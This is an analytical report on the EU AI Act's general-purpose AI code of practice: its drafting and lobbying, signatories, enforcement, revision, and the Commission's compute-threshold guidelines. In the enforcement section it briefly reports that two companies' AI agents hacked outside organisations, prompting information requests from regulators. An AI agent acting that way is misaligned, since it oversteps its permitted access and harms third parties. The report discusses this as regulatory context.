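The first draft of the code listed six systemic risks, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2024): offensive cyber capabilities; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. In the second draft, the chairs split the list into systemic risks, which companies had to assess, and a weaker category of additional risks for them to consider. In the third, they moved large-scale illegal discrimination into the weaker category.

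The final code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The list leaves out discrimination and automated AI research. But signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. These can include discrimination if the company, which makes the initial judgement, finds that its model poses a systemic risk of that kind.

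The first draft of the code had a measure on assessments by independent experts, and the second had a commitment on external risk assessment. The third draft would have required providers to obtain an external assessment before putting a systemic-risk model on the market. The final code is narrower, requiring external evaluation only in specific circumstances, according to Soder and Prović.

The copyright rules also became weaker. *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), an investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and the German organisation LobbyControl, compares the second draft with the third. Under the second, companies would have had to carry out "copyright due diligence" on data sets they got from others. Under the third, they would only have had to make reasonable efforts to get adequate information about those data sets. The final code has no measure on such data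 sets.

### The final code

The transparency chapter applies to all providers of general-purpose AI models, apart from some open-source ones. It includes a standard form for documenting each model. Businesses that build on the model get some of this information, and the AI Office can request the rest if it states a legal basis.

The copyright chapter has five measures. One is to identify and respect rights reservations when collecting data from the web, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025). A rights reservation is a notice by which a copyright holder forbids data mining of a work. Companies also promise not to get around paywalls and to keep their crawlers away from known piracy sites. Following the chapter helps a company show that it complies with the AI Act, but courts still decide whether it has broken copyright law.

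The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of systemic-risk models and contains ten commitments:

1. Write a safety and security framework, which sets out in advance how the company will manage systemic risks and which levels of risk it will accept.
2. Identify the systemic risks that a model could pose.
3. Analyse how likely and how severe they are, partly by testing the model.
4. Compare the results with the acceptable levels and decide whether to go ahead.
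5. Build in safeguards against harmful behaviour and misuse.
6. Protect the model, especially unreleased weights, against theft.
7. Send the AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards around the time of release.
8. Make named parts of the organisation responsible for systemic risk, and give them the resources they need.
9. Track serious incidents and report them.
10. Keep further records and publish summaries where these are needed.

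Soder and Prović point out that the chapter requires "state of the art" safeguards without specifying which ones. The requirement can therefore rise as the technology improves, but it is less precise than the indicators would have been. They also note that the chairs cut back whistleblower protections. The first two drafts had separate provisions for these, but the final code only refers to the existing EU directive, which probably does not protect employees in the United States, where many of the largest AI companies are.

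### Who could reach the drafters

Civil-society groups took part in the process although the AI Act did not require their involvement, but industry had many more participants. *Democracy and Electoral Processes*, a statement by the European Partnership for Democracy (EPD), puts civil society at 11% of participants and industry at nearly half. EPD is itself part of civil society and does not explain how it calculated these shares. They could differ depending on whether it counted individuals or organisations. The AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations.

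Civil society is about as scarce in the EU's ordinary standard-setting. It makes up 9% of the members of the committee that writes the European AI standards, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025). Nobody voted on the code, so who could talk to the chairs, and when, matters more than these shares.

Model providers could talk directly to the people drafting the code. They had their own workshops in each round because they were the companies that would have to follow the code, as the European Commission explained in *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024). The AI Office promised to send high-level minutes to all participants, but sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that the minutes never arrived. The group also reported that 15 of the companies on the invitation list, nearly half the total, were from the US.

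Other participants found it harder to be heard. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, these participants submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted on them, and the AI Office normally took up the ten most popular. They could not unmute themselves or write in a chat, and they sometimes had to apply to speak about a document before seeing it. Many civil-society organisations had only one or two people to follow the whole process.

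The organisers held a separate workshop for civil society only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of the rights organisation Article 19, who took part, said the organisers told participants that only minor changes were still possible. This late timing is the most convincing part of the complaint about the workshops. There are good reasons to ask companies whether a safety test is feasible, and they apply equally to asking civil-society groups about discrimination while the list of risks can still change.

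Google made the opposite complaint in January 2025, telling the Commission that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. That was true of the plenary, where a few dozen developers took part alongside hundreds of other organisations, but the provider workshops more than offset this.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also objected to the consultants who supported the AI Office: Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies. All three had business ties to large technology companies. Wavestone had helped Microsoft promote its AI assistant in France. The two groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, as Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told them that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest. But the consultants may have done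 more than clerical work. Insiders said they reviewed or summarised written comments, and the chairs may have depended on those summaries because they had hundreds of submissions to read in a few weeks.

The most serious charge concerns the last stage of drafting. After comments on the third draft closed on 30 March 2025, the public waited 102 days for another version, more than a third of the drafting period. In June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, accused the Commission of holding bilateral meetings with a few leading US companies and giving them exclusive access to the latest text. Paul Nemitz had retired from a senior post at the Commission earlier that year. A group of members of the European Parliament made a similar complaint in July, reported by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. They objected to significant late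 changes on which the Commission had not consulted Parliament, and wrote that most providers had "reportedly" received the full final draft.

None of these accounts includes documents that would prove the charge, and the word "reportedly" suggests that the members of Parliament were relying on others. Gardhouse and colleagues also conclude that industry shaped the code significantly, but they cite the June article, and Amin Oueslati is an author of both, so the two should not count as independent evidence. If the charge is true, it matters more than the workshops do, because other participants could respond in the next round to what companies achieved in a workshop, but no round followed the final draft.

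### Complaints about law and procedure

Companies argued that the drafts went beyond the AI Act. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper, and Google and Microsoft made the same argument to member states. The US mission to the EU also sent the Commission a letter opposing the code, as Euronews (2025) reported. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology lobby group, still found the final text too prescriptive and said that the rules on copyright complaints had got worse.

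The legal scholar Martin Ebers partly agreed with the companies in *When Guidance Becomes Overreach*, an article on the third draft that Verfassungsblog published in April 2025. His main example was external assessment. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models, but not to bring in outsiders to do it. Ebers accepted that requiring this might be reasonable, but objected that a code exists to clarify the obligations legislators set, and that its drafters have no mandate to add new ones.

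This is a strong argument against requiring external testing in every case, though it does not rule out such testing altogether. Recital 114 of the Act mentions independent external testing, where appropriate, as one way to carry out the evaluations. The final code, which provides for external evaluation only in some cases, is closer to the recital's wording than the third draft was.

*The AI Act's GPAI Code* suggests separating the legal minimum from extra voluntary commitments, and not punishing companies that fall short on the extras. This would help with measures that clearly go beyond the Act, but it would not settle what Article 55 requires, which is what most of the argument was about.

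Ebers also criticised how the code was drafted. An EU regulation governs how European standards bodies work, but the code's drafters had only Article 56 of the AI Act, which lets the AI Office decide whom to invite and how to proceed. In Ebers' view, the process therefore had no structured rules, too many participants and too little time, and was led by academics who often had no background in law or standard-setting.

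He exaggerated when he wrote that Parliament had no input and member states no oversight. The chairs met national experts on 27 November 2024 and the AI Board on 10 December, and presented their work to a parliamentary working group the next day, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). But these briefings gave nobody the power to change or stop the text, and no rule would have prevented the AI Office from sharing a late draft with only some participants, as it is alleged to have done.

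The best defence of the process is a comparison with the alternatives. *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), a comment from the London think tank Chatham House, calls the process transparent, inclusive and a model other governments can learn from, but acknowledges that the speed and the technical knowledge required kept some people out. Soder and Prović add that traditional standards bodies allow little public input and charge participation fees that can exclude smaller organisations. The code's three drafts were public, so anyone could see how the text changed between November and March. The defence is convincing for those months but much weaker for the last 102 days.

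The Partnership on AI, which took part in the process, was pleased with the result. Its paper *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* reports that the final code reflects most of its recommendations, including external evaluation for some models. Large technology companies founded the Partnership, a non-profit, but its members also include civil-society groups, so its success is not clearly a win for either industry or civil society.

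### How much the drafts reveal about influence

Comparing the code's drafts shows what changed and when, and lobbying papers show who had asked for the change. The best-documented case is discrimination. In lobbying papers submitted to member states, Google and Microsoft argued in identical wording that large-scale illegal discrimination should be an optional risk, and the chairs made it optional in the third draft.

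The sequence fits corporate influence, but the chairs may instead have reached their decision from the Act's text, without any influence from lobbying. Under the third draft, a company had to consider an optional risk if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. Both conditions come from the Act's definition of systemic risk. The chairs could have decided that discrimination fails the second condition because much weaker AI systems discriminate too. But the same definition mentions effects on fundamental rights, so they could also have reached the opposite conclusion. They chose the option that Google and Microsoft wanted.

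It is even harder to tell why the final code narrowed external evaluation. Companies opposed it, but Ebers made the same objection on legal grounds, so the change could be a response to either.

A handful of cases also cannot show which side did better overall. Suppose companies and civil-society groups each made 100 requests, and the chairs accepted 30 from each side. Someone who studied only the companies' requests would find 30 successes, which could look alarming even though civil-society groups had done equally well. Equal numbers could also mislead if the companies won on the points that mattered most. A fair test would need all the submissions, a judgement of how important each request was, and the chairs' reasons for accepting or rejecting it.

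The changes after March were mixed. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, said members had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright in the final text. But he also joined the complaint that the Commission had allowed late cuts to public transparency and weaker rules on risk.

Companies would have had considerable influence even without special access, because the code is voluntary and would have been of little practical use if no major developer had signed it. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that some officials treated signatures as the measure of success, and that this let companies weaken the text by threatening not to sign. Civil-society groups had no comparable threat. When Reporters Without Borders walked out, the drafting continued. Equal speaking time and published minutes would have made the process fairer, but they would not have changed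 this imbalance.

### The second code

The AI Office used much the same method for a code on marking and labelling AI-generated content. This code supports the transparency duties in Article 50 of the Act. After a public consultation, the Office held a kick-off plenary on 5 November 2025. Independent chairs led two working groups and published a first draft on 17 December and a second in March 2026. The final code came out in June 2026.

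The code of practice on transparency of AI-generated content has one section for each working group. In one, providers of generative AI systems commit to marking their output in a machine-readable form and making it detectable. In the other, organisations that use such systems professionally commit to labelling deepfakes and certain texts on matters of public interest. A company can sign either section or both, but cannot pick individual commitments within a section, according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026).

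More than 180 organisations have signed, but this is weak evidence of whether the code is more popular than the first, because far more organisations are eligible. They include makers of generative AI systems and businesses that use those systems. Model developers and sellers of watermarking tools may also sign the first section, even though the marking duty does not bind them directly. With so many potential signatories, a single large company's refusal does less damage, so the drafters had less reason to fear one.

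The timing was again tight, as Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026, at most nine weeks after publication. However, the Digital Omnibus on AI gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking their systems' output.

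## What signing the code does and how the code can be revised

A company that breaks a commitment in the code of practice for general-purpose models does not automatically break the law. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its yearly sales for breaching the AI Act, but the Act sets no separate fine for breaching the code. The code matters legally as evidence, because it affects how a company proves that it has met its duties under the Act and what the Commission looks at when it checks compliance.

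### What a signature is worth

Any company that provides a general-purpose AI model, or might do so in future, can sign the code. Someone with authority to bind the company, such as a senior executive, fills in a form and emails it to the AI Office. According to a European Commission Q&A (2025), a signatory may rely on the code to show that it complies with Articles 53 and 55 of the Act, and the Commission focuses on checking whether the company follows the code.

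The code makes supervision simpler for both the Commission and a company, because they can check what the company did against the code's ten commitments. Otherwise, they would have to argue about what "mitigate" in Article 55 requires for each model.

A company that does not sign has the same legal duties, but it must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them. The Commission expects it to report its measures and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the measures in the code. The code therefore has some authority even over companies that rejected it, since they may have to explain, measure by measure, where they differ from it. A company that does not sign may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office knows less about what the company is doing.

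Article 101 of the Act also requires the Commission to take commitments made in a code into account when it sets a fine, but does not specify how. A company that kept nearly all its commitments could reasonably expect a lower fine, but would have a weak case for leniency if it had signed the code and then ignored it.

None of this gives a company a presumption of conformity, which would shift the burden of proof to the authorities. A company can gain that presumption by following a harmonised standard or, under Article 41 of the Act, common specifications, which the Commission may adopt by implementing act if it has requested a standard and not received a suitable one. A company that follows the code has good evidence of compliance, but the Commission is free to decide how much weight to give it. The law firm Covington (2025) explained the difference by noting that companies can also demonstrate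 compliance in ways other than the code, but this does not distinguish the code from harmonised standards, which are also voluntary.

| What the company follows | Effect | Availability for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | The authorities presume compliance unless someone shows otherwise | None; the Commission had not requested any by October 2026 |
| Code of practice | The company can use it as evidence, and the Commission checks whether the company keeps to it | Since August 2025 |
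| The company's own methods | The company must explain how they meet the Act's requirements | Always |

In practice the gap between the first two rows is probably narrow. The Commission and the AI Board have publicly confirmed that the code is adequate, so it would be awkward for the Commission to say that a company had broken the law after following the code faithfully. A court could still decide that the Act requires more than the code does, and a signatory would then have less protection than a company that had followed a standard.

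The code was also meant to be temporary. Under Article 53, companies can rely on a code only until a harmonised standard comes out. *An introduction to Codes of Practice for the AI Act*, on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act, describes codes as a bridge to the standards. Nobody has started on the standards, so the code may have to last for years.

Signing had a further advantage in the first year. According to Covington, the Commission promised in July 2025 that until 2 August 2026 it would "not reproach" signatories for violating the Act if they had not yet implemented every commitment. In another version of the same answer, the Commission wrote only that it would "not necessarily" consider such companies to have broken their commitments. This wording gives companies much less to rely on, and the Commission needed no procedure to switch between the two.

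### Who signed and who refused

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a European Commission web page, listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. An earlier version of the list had 28 names. By September, eight of those were no longer listed and one company had joined. The Commission gave no reason. All eight were small or little-known organisations, such as Lawise and Virtuo Turing, so they may have withdrawn, or the Commission may have concluded that they did not provide general-purpose models.

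Companies without a systemic-risk model may sign the safety and security chapter voluntarily and choose which of their models it covers, so a full signature does not mean that a company has a systemic-risk model. The number of signatories that manage systemic risks under the code is therefore probably well below 21.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It had criticised the copyright rules as overreach. It can use the code to demonstrate compliance with Article 55, but must use other adequate means to demonstrate that it meets its documentation and copyright duties.

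Meta refused to sign, arguing in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* reported in early 2026 that Meta was still absent, and it was not on the September list either. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, three of the leading Chinese developers, were also missing from that list. If these companies put models on the EU market, the Act binds them just as it binds the signatories.

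### What enforcement has shown so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Dozens of companies received them, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not say which ones.

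OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies under the most visible pressure, are both full signatories. In October, Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had sent information requests to the two companies, whose AI agents had hacked outside organisations that summer. The AI Office had found the documents they had shared voluntarily insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. In November, the Commission asked both for more details, including how they had changed their risk assessments (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that formal investigations could open in December or January, although the Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the replies.

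Signing therefore does not spare a company close scrutiny after a serious incident. Outsiders cannot tell whether it brings lighter supervision the rest of the time, as the Commission promised. They would need to compare a company that signed, such as Google, with one that did not, such as Meta, and the Commission has not published how many requests either received.

The subjects of the requests suggest that the code is shaping enforcement. Virkkunen listed security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. External evaluation appears in the code but not in Article 55. If the AI Office put the same questions to companies that had not signed, it was in effect using the code as a checklist for everyone.

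It is harder to find out whether signatories do what they promised. Two days before enforcement began, Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reported that OpenAI had outlined how its work matched the code. The AI Office can use such an account but has to take most of it on trust. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and two other organisations complained that the most demanding obligations depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

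The Commission had expected signatories to be open about their measures and to earn more trust in return. In March 2026, however, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* that, according to an AI Office official, larger providers were hesitant to share information, while some smaller ones had been more forthcoming. The official did not name the larger providers, but most of the big companies in the market had signed the code. The information that the larger providers held back included the summary of training data that the Act itself requires.

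The AI Office has since opened reporting channels that do not depend on the companies' goodwill. People who work with a provider can report violations through a secure whistleblower tool, and businesses that build on a model can report its provider through another channel, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). These channels could be valuable for the safety and security chapter, since an employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a company skipped a test.

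### How a new version would come about

Under Article 56(8) of the Act, the AI Office encourages and facilitates the review and adaptation of the code. The Commission has promised a review at least every two years. It may update the code sooner if the technology or the risks change, or if experience with the Act gives it reason to, and it may propose a streamlined process for doing so. After an update, the AI Office sends the new text to the signatories and invites them to sign it. A signatory can decline, and it can withdraw from the code at any time.

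As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have begun a revision or proposed the streamlined process. The deadline for reviewing the text is 10 July 2027, two years after the code's publication, and the review could conclude that nothing needs to change. If the AI Office held a new kick-off meeting on 1 January 2027 and drafting took 283 days, as it did the first time, the new version would come out in October 2027.

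A stricter version of the code would bind only the companies that sign again, which is the obvious weakness of this procedure. Suppose the AI Office revived the third draft's requirement for an external assessment before every systemic-risk model goes on the market. A developer that signed would have to pay for the assessments and wait for them, while a competitor could avoid the expense and delay by keeping to the 2025 version.

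If the AI Office still considers the 2025 version adequate, the competitor loses nothing by refusing. If the office declares it out of date, the competitor has to show compliance in other ways, and the Commission will probably compare its measures with the new code. The second approach would put pressure on companies to sign, but the Commission has not said which it would take. A company that signed in good faith in 2025 would have grounds to complain if the Commission withdrew its approval of that version without a change in the technology or the risks to justify it.

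Loosening the code is much easier than tightening it, because few companies would refuse to sign a less demanding version. Each revision would also reopen the bargaining of 2025, when companies could press for a weaker text by threatening not to sign. They could now also threaten to leave a code that the Commission has relied on for two years.

### Changing the code's meaning without reopening it

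The AI Office can avoid these problems by explaining what the text means instead of revising it. Many of the commitments use open terms such as "appropriate" or "state of the art", so an explanation can considerably change what a company has to do.

Its main forum for this is the Signatory Taskforce, which it announced on 2 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Establishment of the Signatory Taskforce of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2026). The AI Office chairs it, and most signatories have joined. Members discuss how to apply the commitments and may comment on draft guidance. The taskforce has to meet only once a year, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*, but it had held its fourth meeting by 17 July.

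At that meeting, participants discussed "marginal-risk" clauses. A company puts such a clause in its safety framework so that it can go ahead with a more capable model if a competitor has already released something potentially unsafe. The reasoning is that another dangerous model adds little to the existing danger. If every developer reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the standard for all. The AI Office said signatories should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026).

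That is a substantial restriction on one of the most important exceptions in a safety framework, and the AI Office stated it without a draft, a comment period or a vote. The statement is not binding, but it came from the office that supervises the signatories, so a company that uses such a clause more freely can expect questions.

At the meeting, the AI Office also discussed a copyright measure and told signatories that rights holders must be able to find out which web crawlers a company uses for training and whether those crawlers follow robots.txt, the file that lists which parts of a website crawlers should not access. Rights holders have the most direct interest in that measure, but they are not members of the taskforce. Civil-society groups and companies that did not sign the code are not members either. The taskforce may invite views from outsiders, its comments on guidance do not replace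 public consultations, and the AI Office has published the list of members. Even so, access is far narrower than it was during the drafting of the code, when almost 1,000 people could at least send in comments.

What the code requires can also be updated through terms that refer to something outside it. Signatories promise to respect robots.txt and other "appropriate" machine-readable protocols that rights holders use to opt out of data mining. In December 2025 the Commission opened a public consultation on such protocols, according to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* (2025). If the Commission settles on a list, signatories will in practice have to respect the protocols on it, and the Commission could add new ones later without changing the code. This is more open than the taskforce, because anyone can respond to a public consultation.

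The Commission also publishes studies of what the code means. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, covers Commitment 8, under which companies decide who is responsible for systemic risk. The commitment divides the work into four roles: overseeing how the company manages risk, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring the owners, and giving assurance that the arrangements work. In a typical company, these might fall to a board committee, the managers who develop the model, a chief risk officer and the internal auditors.

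The study interprets the commitment much as a court would interpret a statute, by the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and the purpose. It combines this reading with practices from other safety-critical industries to produce priorities and a detailed checklist. The checklist has no legal force, but a company that follows it will have a good answer if the AI Office asks how it allocated responsibility. A company that does something else will probably want an explanation ready. The study appeared more than fifteen months after the code was published, which is longer than the whole code took to draft, so interpreting a code is not always faster than drafting one.

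The AI Office can interpret terms in the code such as "appropriate resources", but it cannot use interpretation to add a duty that the text does not support, such as an external assessment of every model. Signatories could object that they never agreed to that duty, and they would be free to leave the code.

### General validity and why the legislators removed it

Under Article 56(6) of the original Act, the Commission could approve a code by implementing act and give it general validity across the EU. Covington expected the Commission to do this for the general-purpose code after the adequacy assessment. The Commission apparently never did, and it lost the power on 27 July 2026, when the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force and replaced the paragraph.

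General validity would probably not have made the code compulsory. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation uses the same phrase for codes of conduct on personal data, which bind only the organisations that adhere to them. Covington similarly thought that approval would have confirmed the code as a means of demonstrating compliance but still not created a presumption of conformity. Meta could probably have declined to sign an approved code, as it did with the existing one.

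If so, there was a reasonable case for removing the power. The Omnibus' preamble describes codes as having limited legal effect, and a binding act that approves a non-binding text could confuse companies about which of the two they have to obey. Approval would also have slowed revision, because the Commission would presumably have needed another implementing act for every new version. And it would have given official status to a text that outside experts wrote and nobody voted on.

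However, approval would have required a vote by the member states. They now only advise on the code through the AI Board, so removing the approval power took away elected governments' only formal chance to block it. Signatories also lost the prospect of a firmer legal status, which might have encouraged them to accept stricter commitments. The overall loss was modest, since the Commission had not used the power for nearly two years, but the member states' vote had some value.

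### Common rules under Article 56(9)

The Commission may still adopt binding common rules under Article 56(9) if the AI Office finds the code inadequate. It could also have adopted them if the drafters had failed to finish the code by 2 August 2025. These rules would bind Meta and the Chinese developers too, and no company could withdraw from them.

The Commission would have to adopt them through the examination procedure, which a 2011 EU regulation sets out for implementing acts. The Commission sends its draft to a committee with one representative from each member state, normally at least 14 days before the meeting. A Commission official chairs the meeting but does not vote. The committee decides by qualified majority, which requires at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

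If a qualified majority supports the draft, the Commission adopts it. If a qualified majority opposes it, the Commission cannot adopt it as it stands, but may submit an amended version within two months or take the original to an appeal committee within one month. The appeal committee also consists of member-state representatives, usually more senior ones.

Often neither side has a qualified majority. If 12 states vote in favour, eight vote against and seven abstain, for example, the committee has given no opinion, and the Commission may normally adopt the draft anyway. It may not do so if at least 14 states oppose the draft, or if the draft concerns the protection of human health or safety. Common rules on systemic risk could well fall under the health or safety exception. The Commission would then have to amend the draft or take it to the appeal committee, and could adopt it if that committee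 also gave no opinion.

The Parliament and the Council can each only tell the Commission that a draft goes beyond the powers in the Act. The Commission must then review the draft but may keep it.

The procedure would take about 11 weeks from a finished draft, on the same assumptions as the earlier estimate for a delegated act: four for public comments, four for revision and translation, two for the committee's notice period and one for adoption and publication. A delegated act would take twice as long. The Commission could also save time on the draft by copying much of the code, although the rules could only specify how to carry out duties already in the Act.

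The main obstacle to using this power is that the AI Office would first have to find the code inadequate, even though the Commission has endorsed it and 21 companies have signed it in full. The Commission cannot extend the code to the companies that refused to sign just because it works well for those that did. A finding of inadequacy would be most credible after a change in the technology that the code plainly fails to cover. A company might still argue that Article 56(9) was meant only for the first assessment in 2025, but the Act requires the Commission to keep evaluating whether codes achieve their objectives, which suggests that a later finding would count too.

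## Commission guidelines and who falls under the rules

Before a company decides whether to sign the code of practice, it has to know whether it provides a general-purpose AI model. The AI Act's definition depends on whether a model "displays significant generality", which gives a small developer little guidance. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines that add numerical criteria to this definition. They do not bind companies, but they largely determine who the Commission treats as having duties under the Act.

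### How the Commission makes guidelines

Article 96 of the Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying the Act in practice. The current text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 96*, lists seven subjects, including the banned practices and the transparency duties. General-purpose models are not among them, but the list is open-ended, so the Commission could write guidelines on them.

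The AI Office drafts the guidelines, and the Commission normally publishes the draft for comment and discusses it with the AI Board before approving the final text. Article 96 does not require a public consultation. It also did not require the Commission to involve the Board until the Digital Omnibus on AI added that duty, as the old and new wording in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96* shows. The Board only advises, and neither the Parliament nor the Council can veto the guidelines.

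The European Commission can save time by approving the content of guidelines first and adopting them formally once the translations are ready. It did this with its guidelines on the transparency duties in Article 50, so companies could read the approved English text 13 days before the duties began. *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, states that the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption.

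Replacing guidelines is just as simple. The Commission updates them when it considers this necessary, on its own initiative or at the request of the member states or the AI Office. It need not give notice or wait for objections, so changing one number would probably take weeks, mostly for consulting the Board and translating the text.

### The 10^23 criterion

The Commission opened a one-month consultation on the guidelines for general-purpose models on 22 April 2025. It had planned to publish the guidelines in May or June, but approved their content on 18 July, 15 days before Chapter V began to apply.

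Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. This computing threshold is a hundredth of the one for the systemic-risk tier. A model trained with 10^24 operations is still not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, and an unusually versatile model trained with fewer than 10^23 can be.

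The Commission derived the compute threshold from the Act's preamble, which describes models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, as general-purpose. It then looked up how much computation went into some models of about that size. The April draft, the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), used four examples, ranging from 3 × 10^21 to 1.2 × 10^23 operations, and proposed a threshold of 10^22. The final text used eight examples, ranging from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23, and raised the threshold to 10^23. The Commission dropped the draft's two smallest examples because non-commercial groups had trained those models only for research.

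The tenfold increase thus came from a different choice of examples, not from new evidence about what models can do. One of the dropped models had 1.1 billion parameters and was trained on three trillion tokens. It seems to fit the description in the preamble, but its training used only a fifth of the computation set by the final criterion.

| Question | Draft, April 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
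|---|---|---|
| When is a model general-purpose? | Presumed above 10^22 operations if it generates text or images | Normally above 10^23 operations if it generates language, or images or video from text |
| When does a company that modifies a model become its provider? | Above about 3 × 10^21 operations | Above a third of the original model's training computation |
| Can the original provider's further training create a new model? | Yes, above about 3 × 10^21 operations | No |
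| How precise must an estimate of the computation be? | Approximations within 5% are acceptable | Within 30% |
| May an open-source licence forbid dangerous uses? | No | Yes, if the restriction is proportionate |

Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, points out that the Commission also replaced the presumption with an "indicative criterion". The weaker term suits a non-binding text, because legislators can put the burden of proof on a company, as they did with the 10^25 threshold, but the Commission can hardly do so through guidelines.

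Most of these changes eased the burden on companies. Foo's Reuters report from the day of publication, *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply*, described the guidelines as partly a response to companies' complaints about that burden. The Commission raised the lower threshold tenfold without giving the Parliament or the Council a chance to object, whereas the same increase in the 10^25 threshold would have needed a delegated act.

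### The one-third rule

Many European businesses modify existing models instead of developing their own, a Commission spokesperson told the technology news site The Stack. Under the guidelines, such a business becomes the provider of the modified model only if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of a significant change is that the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the business can't find out or estimate that amount, the threshold is a third of 10^25 floating-point operations for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 for any other.

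Suppose an imaginary software company wants to adapt a model with 10 billion parameters that its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives

6 × 10^10 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^23 operations.

A third of that is 3 × 10^23. The number of parameters stays the same, so the company reaches this threshold when it trains the model on another five trillion tokens.

| Further training | Operations | Share of the original | Provider under the draft? | Provider under the final text? |
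|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10^21 | 0.13% | No | No |
| 200 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10^22 | 1.3% | Yes | No |
| 4.5 trillion tokens | 2.7 × 10^23 | 30% | Yes | No |
| 6 trillion tokens | 3.6 × 10^23 | 40% | Yes | Yes |

Orrick describes the threshold for modifiers as the same in both versions, but the draft used a fixed number. For this model, the threshold rose from about 56 billion tokens to five trillion.

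If the Commission now changed the fraction from a third to a quarter, the company in the third row would become a provider, even though neither the Act nor the model had changed. It would have to document its modification, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the data it had added, and the Commission could fine it if it didn't. The company could still argue in court that its modification was not significant, but few companies would want to risk a fine to make that point, so they have to treat the fraction almost as if it were law.

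The Commission argues for a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same data takes more computation, so a fixed threshold would catch companies that make small changes to large models. But a relative threshold also treats companies differently when they use similar amounts of computation. The company in the third row uses 2.7 × 10^23 operations and has no duties as a provider. A start-up that used the same amount to train a language model from scratch would normally have all the duties in the lower tier.

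The final rule may also leave a gap just below the systemic-risk tier. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and another company adds 2 × 10^24, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. Under the draft, the second company would have had to assess systemic risk if it knew the original figure. The Commission reasoned that otherwise nobody would have assessed the model, because the original was below the threshold. The final text dropped this test for companies that modify models. Because the second company added only 22% to the original compute, it would normally not be a provider. The Commission could still designate the model or find that the change was significant, but only if it knew about the model.

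The guidelines' rules for counting computation also affect which models fall into the systemic-risk tier. As Erben and colleagues had recommended, when a developer merges several models, the Commission counts the training of all of them, not only the largest. For distillation, by contrast, it does not count the computation used to train the stronger model. A developer can therefore distill a model trained with 10^26 operations and still stay below the 10^25 threshold.

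### The guidelines on high-risk systems

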